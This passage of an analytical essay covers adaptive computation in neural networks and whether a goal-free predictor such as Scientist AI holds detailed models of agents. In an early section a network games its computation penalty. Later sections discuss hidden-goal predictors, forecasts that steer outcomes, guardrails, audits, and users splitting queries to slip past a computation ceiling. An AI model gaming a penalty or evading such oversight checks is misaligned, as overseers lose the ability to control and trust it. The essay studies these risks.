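On simple problems, the networks often learned to use more steps on inputs that needed them. One task was to decide whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones had an odd or even number of ones. An ordinary network was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks with adaptive steps were wrong less than 5% of the time if the penalty for each step was low enough, and in the more successful ones the number of steps rose in proportion to the length of the list. When the penalty was high, networks used about the same number of steps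 on every input and made many more errors on long lists, as expected under the policy of accepting errors.

Networks showed something like amortisation on another task, which required applying a chain of up to ten logical operations. Those without extra steps did well on chains of up to five but much worse on longer ones. Graves suggests that a network can learn about five operations as a single combined step and has to work through longer chains bit by bit. The data didn't fully fit this explanation, since some networks took more than ten steps on a single operation.

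The results for ordinary text were less encouraging. Graves trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia pages, and adaptive computation made almost no difference to the error rate. The networks took extra steps at spaces, and more at commas and full stops, where a new word or clause begins. They took no extra steps on random identification numbers, although their predictions there were very uncertain. A good trigger should do the same, because more computation can't help predict a random number. A trigger that fires whenever the answer is uncertain would start an unnecessary fine run at every digit.

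Penalizing computation can also go wrong. When Graves penalized the expected number of steps instead, the networks learned to assign a high probability to stopping at the first step but kept computing. They made the final step's outputs large enough to dominate the answer despite that step's low probability, so they computed for a long time and received only a small penalty. How well a learned trigger limits computation therefore depends on how the penalty measures it.

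Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the rival policy with a network that repeats its computation the same number of times, more than once, on every input. It did as well as adaptive computation time on the tasks they studied. Some of the improvement that Graves reported may therefore have come from taking more steps, not from choosing when to take them. None of these tasks involves predicting an agent, unless predicting Wikipedia text counts as predicting the people who wrote it.

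### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks

Games give clearer evidence that the detail inside a network varies with the situation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela. The network ran without the engine's usual search, so it had to choose each move in one pass through its 15 layers.

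Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each solution begins with a move by the player, a reply, and another move by the player. They then replaced the network's activations on one square of the board with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the player's second move lands reduced the probability the network gave to the correct first move, for example from 50% to 13%. The effect on most other squares was much smaller. A simple classifier could also predict the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

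The network therefore represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one, at least in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that it happens in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead varies strongly between positions and can extend to seven moves, counting both players' moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in the same network, so the detail a network represents doesn't always determine its answer.

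This variation saves no computing time, because every position takes the same 15 layers, but it shows that a network's activations can hold more detail about the future in some positions than in others. It is weak evidence about models of agents, because the look-ahead concerns the best continuation, which assumes an ideal opponent. Changing the activations where the opponent's reply would land also had much less effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious.

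Amortisation and search can also work together in chess. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model on 54 billion chess moves, each with a strong engine's estimate of how good it was. This is amortisation on a very large scale, since the model learns to produce in one go what the engine finds by searching. Chess has a vast number of possible positions, and even after all this training, adding search during play made the model substantially stronger. The researchers also trained a version to write out the search, and it played better the more search it was allowed.

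The best evidence for a learned decision to compute longer comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a recurrent network that loses 0.1 for each step and earns 10 for finishing a level. The network sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching any boxes.

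Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the circles give the network time to plan. They read the network's planned box movements from its activations and found that these plans were worse when a circle began than at similar moments without one, at about 51% versus 68% on a measure of accuracy. The plans also improved faster during circles. Giving the network six extra steps of computation before its first move in a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained it with a do-nothing action that carried a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circles with that action.

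Circling for six steps lowers the reward by 0.6, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by 6 percentage points, or by less if one also counts the steps that a stuck network wastes. The network learned in training, without a designed trigger, to take this extra computing time when its plan was poor and a mistake could be permanent.

During training, the benefit of free thinking steps grew and then plateaued on hard levels, but it peaked early and then slowly declined on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned better rules for when to think on medium levels. The decline would also fit amortisation, with the network learning to handle medium levels without the free steps.

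In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a similar network and found that its plans appear in training at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computation. They compare the planning to a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that their network compares the values of several complete plans, though they have little confidence in that result. Sokoban has no other agents, and the network plans only its own moves.

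### How language models look up what a character believes

Work on stories deals with agents more directly. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave language models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. They swapped activations between stories to find out how the models arrive at the answer.

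As a model reads, it attaches markers to each drink that record which character and container it belongs to. When the question names a character and a container, the model uses the markers to find the right drink and fetches the word. If the story says that one character can see the other, another marker lets the model add what the first character saw to what that character knows. In Llama-3-70B, the most closely analysed model, the final fetching step happens between layers 52 and 56.

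Prakash and colleagues think this mechanism develops because a model doesn't know in advance what the questions will be. With ten characters and ten objects, there are 100 beliefs about objects and another 900 about what one character thinks another believes. Storing the facts with markers takes much less room than working out all of these beliefs in case somebody asks.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a similar division of labour. If a story says that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, the model stores each colour in a form that doesn't show whether it is a belief or a fact. Activations at the question then determine which colour the model reads out. When a model had to work out Anna's belief from what she had seen, changing what she saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. Models with 7 billion parameters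 could do this reliably but those with 3 billion could not, so the ability seems to need a certain capacity.

This is the closest thing in these studies to adding detail about a mind when a query calls for it. But the detail is a single fact that a character has or hasn't learned, and the model looks it up without simulating how she thinks. The lookup takes no more computing time than processing any other token. Steele and colleagues' stimuli also don't test whether a model uses a character's belief to predict her actions.

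That last step is not automatic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which state other people's mental states correctly don't always act in line with them, and that small changes to a test can spoil their performance. The question "What does Anna believe?" prompts a model to look up her belief, but "Where will Anna go?" may not, although the answer depends on the same belief. If this is why the models fail, they have the finer detail but lack a reliable trigger for using it.

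In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic identify a set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they argue that this set, the workspace, serves deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing stays automatic. If a model used the workspace only on queries that need deliberate reasoning, the workspace would be a natural place to look for agent models that are active only some of the time. Such selective use would still save capacity but not time, and the general claim isn't about models of agents.

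### Does reasoning length follow difficulty?

Reasoning models can vary their computing time widely, so they offer the most direct test of whether training produces a useful trigger. The best amount of reasoning depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied how many tokens a model could use on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The best limit was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. Reasoning for too long lowered accuracy.

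Harder problems aren't always worth more computation, though. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a paper on where to allocate reasoning, sorted questions by how often a model solved them. Answer length made little difference on questions the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. It mattered on questions the model solved some of the time, where accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer. The ideal rule implies this pattern, because it depends on how much the extra computation would improve the answer.

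The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models tend to reason at great length about simple problems and too briefly about complex ones. On trivial problems, they can produce tens or even hundreds of times as much text as a model without reasoning, for almost no gain in accuracy.

The training method may be partly responsible. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training typically rewards a correct answer within a fixed token limit. There is no penalty for using more tokens below that limit, so a model learns to use many. Graves expected his networks to do the same with computation steps if there were no penalty for extra ones.

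Training can better match the length of a model's reasoning to the difficulty of a question if it aims to do so. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes a model for images and text that learns how long to reason. Its shortest answers came on easy examples and its longest on hard ones. But an example counted as hard when both this model and a comparison model got it wrong. A model may write more when it is going wrong, so this definition could explain some of the correlation. The paper also reports no clear relation between length and accuracy on tests that mainly require reading an image correctly, where more text doesn't help if the model has misread the image.

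*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) suggests a better measure of difficulty. It cuts off a model's reasoning after each step to find the earliest point at which the model can give the right answer. The amount of reasoning up to that point is the problem's difficulty for that model. A good trigger should stop the model soon after that point, and the length of any further text measures the wasted computation.

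Nearly all of this work is on mathematics and similar problems. An exception is *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks. Limiting the number of reasoning tokens gave better results than letting the models choose their own length, even on simpler tests. On a test of nested beliefs, the best limit was about 1,000 tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2,000 for a larger one. A model's learned trigger is doing harm on questions where a fixed limit beats its own choice. The paper concludes that no single limit is best and that models need to adapt their length to the question. The models tested were fairly small by October 2026 standards, and the strongest current ones may choose better.

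Of these experiments, only those on interacting automata, characters' beliefs and theory-of-mind tests concern agents other than the network itself. None of them penalized a network for computation and then measured whether it used more computation on the agents that a coarse description gets wrong.

A fairly simple experiment would be to train a recurrent predictor on people walking through mazes like Pöppel and Kopp's, with a small penalty for each step of computation. Some walkers would know where their exit is and the rest would have to search for it, with the share of searchers varied from 1% to 20%. If the expected-cost argument is right, the predictor should use the same amount of computation on everyone when searchers are rare, and more on searchers once their share passes some threshold. Testing it on a kind of false belief absent from training would distinguish switching from amortisation.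 Comparing it with a predictor that has a constant number of steps and the same average computation, like the one built by Fojo and colleagues, would show whether choosing when to compute helps.

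## What it means to say that such a model contains no detailed agents

The claim that a world model contains no detailed agents can mean three things. It can mean that the model's parameters hold no account of how any agent thinks, that the system runs no such account while it answers a given query, or that no permitted query would make it run one.

If no detail is reachable, none is active on any permitted query. But detail that is inactive on most queries is still reachable if even one permitted query starts a detailed simulation. Whether detail is stored is largely a separate matter. A system can store a detailed model that its access rules never let anyone run. It can also run a detailed model that it never stored, by writing one when needed, much as Wong and colleagues' system wrote a new program for each story.

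### A forecasting service and a union negotiator

Suppose a forecasting service answers a million queries a day. It simulates how somebody thinks for ten of them, and for the rest it describes people only by their goals and beliefs, if at all.

One of those ten is about whether the chief negotiator for a city's bus drivers will accept a 3% raise. It is the last hour before a strike, and she has just heard that the city has hired replacement buses. The one-line description of her, that she wants the best deal for her members, gives a probability of about one half, and a strike would be expensive, so the trigger fires. The system builds a simulation in which she weighs the offer, phones two colleagues and runs out of time before she reaches a third. It runs the simulation 2,500 times and reports how often she accepts.

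The system simulates nobody for 99.999% of the day's queries, so "no active detail" is an accurate description of nearly every query. The system still has reachable detail, however rarely it runs a simulation, because any user can ask about the negotiator and then ask the same question about the mayor. An inspector who searches the parameters may also find no model of the negotiator. The parameters hold general knowledge about bargaining and a few facts about her career, and the system assembles the rest when somebody asks.

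Which meaning matters depends on why someone is asking. Stored detail matters if the worry is that the system keeps profiles of private people. If someone is worried that a user could get the system to work out a skilled criminal's next move, reachable detail matters, and the 999,990 harmless queries are irrelevant.

### The claim made for Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the best-known design for a powerful predictor without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an alternative to AI systems that plan and act on their own. One part of it generates theories that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

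*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, is a later, non-technical overview from LawZero, the nonprofit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. It describes a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral, so the generator may produce a misleading argument as long as the estimator evaluates it fairly.

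Both papers treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would have few affordances because it could only give probabilities. To keep it from acquiring goals, its designers would never train it on feedback about what its answers cause in the world, a condition they call consequence invariance. They would also label the training data by source. For example, the data would record that Newton said in 1666 that he had an apple, rather than stating it as fact, and the system would have to infer whether he had one.

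The claim that such a model contains no detailed agents is about the predictor, whose theories may still describe agents. Its designers have never said otherwise. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that a system need not be an agent to model agents scientifically, and that it should be able to understand deceptive agents and predict their behaviour. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, likewise expect an honest predictor to model other agents' planning and deception.

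An example from the 2026 paper shows that a predictor can behave as if it had a goal without containing a model of anybody. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct. If the predictor forecasts 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above 10, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they also push the number toward 10.

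Consequence invariance rules this out by a symmetry argument. If nothing in the past distinguishes a future from its mirror image, the predictor must treat the two alike. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 at +5 must therefore forecast 1/4 at −5, and that second forecast pushes the number away from 10. Bengio and colleagues concede that the rule does not prevent steering towards zero, because that policy is its own mirror image. Someone also still has to choose when several answers would each come true if published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a complementary proposal for handling such forecasts, points out that Scientist AI leaves this choice to the scaffold, the surrounding code that selects which answers to release.

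### Agents inside its theories

The training data alone would force Scientist AI to describe agents. If a text says that a bridge is safe, the system has to infer why someone wrote that. The bridge may be safe, or the author may be trying to sell it. The 2025 proposal includes the author's intentions among the hidden causes to infer. The 2026 paper lists agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things that nobody can observe directly and the system can only estimate, and an intentional description consists of such estimates.

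Limited computing power would affect how much detail these descriptions contain. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a predictor with limited computing power will favour theories that are easy to compute with, so the best theory depends on the context. Quantum physics describes a large molecule in principle, but a predictor that cannot carry out the calculation will do better with approximate rules from chemistry, and for a living cell it will do better with biology. The same reasoning suggests that Scientist AI would describe most people by their goals and simulate a person only when that predicts much better, although Bengio and colleagues do not apply it to people.

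The argument about hidden agendas does not rule out theories that contain agents. The system's prior favours short theories, as Solomonoff's does, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable without explaining any of the data. An accurate description of a real agent also lengthens a theory, but it can make up for its length by explaining data. For the chess player short of time, the simulation saved 0.22 nats per move. If it adds 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, to the theory, it makes up for that after about 3,150 hurried moves, and public game records contain far more than that.

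In the 2026 design, the predictor can also either answer immediately or take longer and use a component called the Explainer, which proposes a small set of statements relevant to the question. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages its answers over several such sets. For the negotiator, the statements might include "she believes the city is bluffing" and "she has spoken to the treasurer". A few such statements amount to an intentional description, but a long chain of them could follow her reasoning step by step.

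The amount of detail about an agent could therefore change from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues count the output of either method as the predictor's answer, and their safety argument does not depend on how much an answer represents about anyone's mind. It is an open question whether training would produce this kind of switching, since their paper is theoretical and reports no trained system.

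### Objections to the design

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that it distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. A program that grades chess moves is a classifier, but if someone always plays the move it grades highest, the program has become a chess player without being changed. Defenders reply that an agent is dangerous because it selects its outputs to bring about certain results, so it would choose different outputs if it expected people to react differently. An honest predictor gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it.

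I find the reply sound for the predictor alone, but less so for the predictor together with its users. Suppose someone asks what an expert agent would do next to reach some goal, does it, reports the result and asks again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that this would turn Scientist AI into an agent. They propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates the probability of harm from an answer and blocks the answer if that probability is above some threshold. The more accurately the predictor models expert agents, the more a user can gain by acting on its answers, so the detail in its theories affects safety even though the safety claim is not about that detail.

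Another objection is that a capable predictor will have to model itself, since it is part of the world and its answers change what people do. The 2025 paper proposes that every query go to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier queries, and that each question be about what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The 2026 design instead trains the predictor to forecast what would happen if the system published a particular answer. Some critics expect such measures to fail once systems become much more capable than people.

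There is also the possibility that training produces a predictor with hidden goals by accident. The 2026 paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the training objective equally well, and *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply this share. For illustration, if at most one such predictor in a billion is dangerous and training favours the dangerous ones by a factor of at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and training without feedback about consequences would not favour predictors that make them. Nobody has measured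 either factor, so the theorem's usefulness depends on those arguments.

In this theorem, a predictor is "dangerous" if its answers, after the guardrail has checked them, make some specified harm much more likely. A predictor would not count as dangerous merely because it accurately simulates a swindler's every thought. The theorem therefore leaves open whether detail about agents is stored, active or reachable.

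The 2026 paper's accuracy result also covers nearly all queries rather than every one, as "no active detail" did for the forecasting service. The paper assumes that the predictor approaches the ideal answers on the queries people actually put to it, and concludes that the share of those queries on which it is overconfident shrinks towards zero with more training. At any given stage, the predictor may still be confidently wrong on rare queries, and the result gives no guarantee about the worst one.

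LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. It adds that LawZero is now researching the last of these.

### Fact mode and questions about agents

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that two limits on users may be enough for a public version of Scientist AI. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form that the training data reserves for established facts, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist would do, in the user's position, to make LSD. Another copy of the system would filter out such questions, along with any others that seemed likely to cause serious harm.

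These limits are meant to prevent misuse, and they may do that well. In fact mode, a user can't get a speech by asking what a persuasive person would say. But the system can still model persuasive people, because the outcome of an election is also a fact, and predicting it may require modelling them.

The ban on questions about agents restricts how a question is worded more than the work of answering it. One of Fornasiere and colleagues' examples of a useful question is whether a given policy will reduce carbon emissions, which mentions no agent. Suppose the policy is a tax on coal power. Its effect depends on whether utilities close their plants or pass on the cost, whether households use less electricity, and whether the next government repeals the tax. If one large utility accounts for most of the possible reduction, the forecast depends mainly on what a dozen board members decide. A system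 that adds detail on demand might simulate them, although the user never asked about them and may not know they exist.

A user could also find out about the board without mentioning it, by asking whether a particular plant will be running in 2030, once with the tax and once without it. The difference between the two answers is a forecast of how the board will respond to the tax.

A stricter filter that rejected every question whose answer depends on what people decide would exclude the emissions question, most of economics and much of medicine, since the benefit of a drug depends on whether patients keep taking it. It would still allow questions about chemistry and astronomy. The filter also needs to model people, because estimating the harm from releasing an answer requires predicting what the user will do with it. That prediction could be a hard query about an agent even when the user's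 question is about a chemical.

The limits would not apply when Scientist AI checks what other AI systems are about to do, which is the use LawZero emphasises most. Whether another system's action would cause harm is a question about an agent's behaviour, and answering it probably requires a lot of detail.

### Looking for stored detail

Interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal computations represent, gives the most direct evidence about stored detail. It is much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. Jenner and colleagues, for example, could read a chess network's planned move from its activations. But a failed search for a model of how people think may mean either that the network has none or that the model takes a form nobody looked for.

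A network with a trillion parameters has only 125 for each of the world's 8 billion people, so it can't hold a separate detailed model of everyone. It can still store a general account of how people think and a few facts about each person, and combine them when needed. Bengio and colleagues use Go to show how little a system has to store. The rules fit on a page of code, but working out good moves from them takes a large network. Likewise, a short description of how people reason could produce a great deal of detail when the system runs it.

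### Sampling for active detail

An inspector can test "no active detail" by drawing queries at random and checking whether the system simulates anyone. Suppose it does so on a share *p* of all queries. The probability that *n* random queries turn up no case is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If the inspector finds nothing in *n* queries, she can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

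| Random queries without a case | Highest rate not ruled out | Cases per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The forecasting service simulates someone on 10 queries per million. An inspector who checked 3,000 random queries would find no simulated people 97% of the time, and that finding would also be consistent with a rate a hundred times higher than the real one.

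The bound assumes that she recognises a simulation when one is running. If she notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and if the system simulates people in a way she can't detect, the sample puts no bound on how often it does so. The bound also applies only to queries like those she sampled, so it may not hold in a week when the whole country is following the bus drivers' talks and thousands of people ask about the negotiator.

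### Searching for reachable detail

Random sampling is a poor test of "no reachable detail" because nearly all the sampled queries are ones where nobody would expect a simulation. A better test concentrates on queries that ought to trigger refinement, where the coarse answer is uncertain, the stakes are high, or the outcome depends on what one person knows. Suppose such queries make up 1 in 10,000 of ordinary traffic, and an inspector tries 300 of them and finds no simulation. The rate among these queries is then below 1%, so they account for at most one simulation per million queries overall. Random sampling would need 3 million queries to establish the same limit.

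At a rate of 1%, someone who deliberately asks hard questions might still get a simulation once in a hundred tries. The test also misses kinds of query the inspector didn't think of. For example, a list of questions that mention people would leave out the one about the coal tax.

Statistical methods such as importance sampling can estimate how often something happens even when it is too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling deliberately draws too many queries of the suspicious kind and then corrects for the excess. Suppose the inspector makes questions about negotiations 10,000 times more common than in real traffic, and 100 of 1,000 queries set off a simulation, all of them about negotiations. She counts each as 1/10,000 of a case, which gives an estimated rate of 10 per million queries. This works only if she already suspects the right kind of query.

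Another method extrapolates from near misses. If the system computes a score for each query and refines when the score passes 10, the inspector can record the scores of ordinary queries. She might find that one in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6. If the pattern continues, one in 100,000 passes 10, which is again 10 per million, and she can estimate this without seeing a simulation. But the pattern may not continue, because a small group of unusual queries could score 15 even though ordinary ones almost never score above 8. Both methods also estimate how rare the detail is, and even a very small rate above zero means that the detail is reachable.

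If interpretability researchers find the internal activity that accompanies a known simulation, they can search for queries that produce more of it, including queries no user has asked. In Scientist AI, they could also read the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues expect an agent's plans to appear there if the system relied on them and could put this into words, but they acknowledge that some internal representations may never reach the Explainer. A fast answer doesn't use the Explainer, so it could draw on a compressed model of the negotiator without leaving a written trace.

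### A ceiling on computation

Each of these tests examines only some queries. A fixed limit on computation per query covers every query, including those nobody has thought of, because no query can activate a model that needs more computation than the limit allows.

How much this rules out depends on how much computation the unwanted detail would take. *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that reproducing the work of a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. A ceiling of 10¹⁵ operations per query would then allow at most ten seconds of a simulated brain on the lowest estimate and a hundredth of a second on the highest. A language model that uses 10¹² operations per token could still write 1,000 tokens, or several paragraphs, under the same ceiling.

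But a cognitive simulation needs far less computation than a simulation of a whole brain. In forty seconds of thought, the chess player considers only a few candidate moves and the replies to them, and the agents in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes examined only a few dozen positions at a time. A limit low enough to rule out simulations this small would also rule out almost everything else.

Users can also get around the ceiling by splitting the work across many queries. Someone who wants a long simulation of the negotiator could ask what she would notice first, put the answer into the next question, and continue for a thousand queries, each under the ceiling. Running a fresh copy for every query doesn't prevent this, since the user gives each new copy the earlier answers. The designers would need to limit the total computation per user or check whether a series of queries adds up to a simulation.

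The ceiling also harms forecasts most on the hard queries where the detail was useful, which makes it a good diagnostic tool. If lowering the ceiling makes forecasts about negotiators much worse and leaves other forecasts unchanged, the system was probably using extra computation on the negotiators. If nothing changes, either the system never simulated them or its simulation was small enough to fit under the ceiling.

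The designers could also restrict what a model of an agent may contain, for example by letting the Explainer write statements about goals and beliefs but not about steps of reasoning. This would come closest to guaranteeing "no reachable detail" by design, though only for the part of the answer that goes through the Explainer. Forecasts about people under time pressure would lose the most accuracy.

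### Whether a detailed model of a person could matter morally

Detail about agents affects what the system can predict. Some philosophers also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person, or at least have experiences.

Bostrom's 2003 paper argues that we may be living in a simulation run by a technologically advanced civilisation. To show that such simulations are feasible, he described how the simulators could add detail only when it is needed. They have to compute only enough that the simulated people don't notice anything wrong. They can leave out the inside of the Earth and needn't simulate every object down to its atoms, and they can fill in microscopic detail when someone is about to look through a microscope.

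Bostrom applied the same idea to people. A simulation might include only a few full minds and surround them with "shadow-people", whom it simulates just well enough to convince the full minds. If shadow-people have no experiences, what happens to them matters much less than what happens to the full minds. He wasn't sure how much computation this would save. He also doubted whether anything could behave exactly like a human being without having experiences. If nothing can, then a shadow-person whom others observe closely enough would have to become a full mind.

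The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem for predictors in his essay *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). The best model of a person may itself be a person, so an AI system that tries to predict people very accurately could create and delete people while answering questions, without anyone intending it.

Of the three meanings of the claim, the one about stored detail matters least here, because a stored description that never runs is more like a biography than a person. Active detail is the most worrying, and the number of simulations matters more than their share of all queries. The forecasting service refines only 10 queries a day, but at 2,500 runs each it simulates somebody 25,000 times. At a billion queries a day, it would do so 25 million times. An audit that found nothing in 3,000 random queries would be reassuring about most forecasts but would do almost nothing to rule out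 such simulations.

I doubt that simulating a hurried chess player's three candidate moves creates anything that can suffer. The question is harder for a simulation of the negotiator that includes her memories, her fear of letting her members down and her sense of time running out, and no theory of consciousness has enough support to settle it.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to avoid settling exactly which models are people. A nonperson predicate is a test that flags every model that is a person, and possibly some that are not, so any model it clears is not a person. A test that flags everything would meet this definition, but the system could then run no models. A useful test has to clear enough models for the system to predict people well. Any reasonable version should clear a one-line intentional description and a count of how often someone crosses the road.

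A ceiling on computation could serve as a crude nonperson predicate, counting as safe to run any model that uses much less computation than a brain. Choosing the ceiling is difficult because Bostrom's figures are estimates of the computation needed to copy a brain, and a more efficient program might have the same experiences with less. The system has to apply the test before it runs the finer model, since running the model might itself do the harm.
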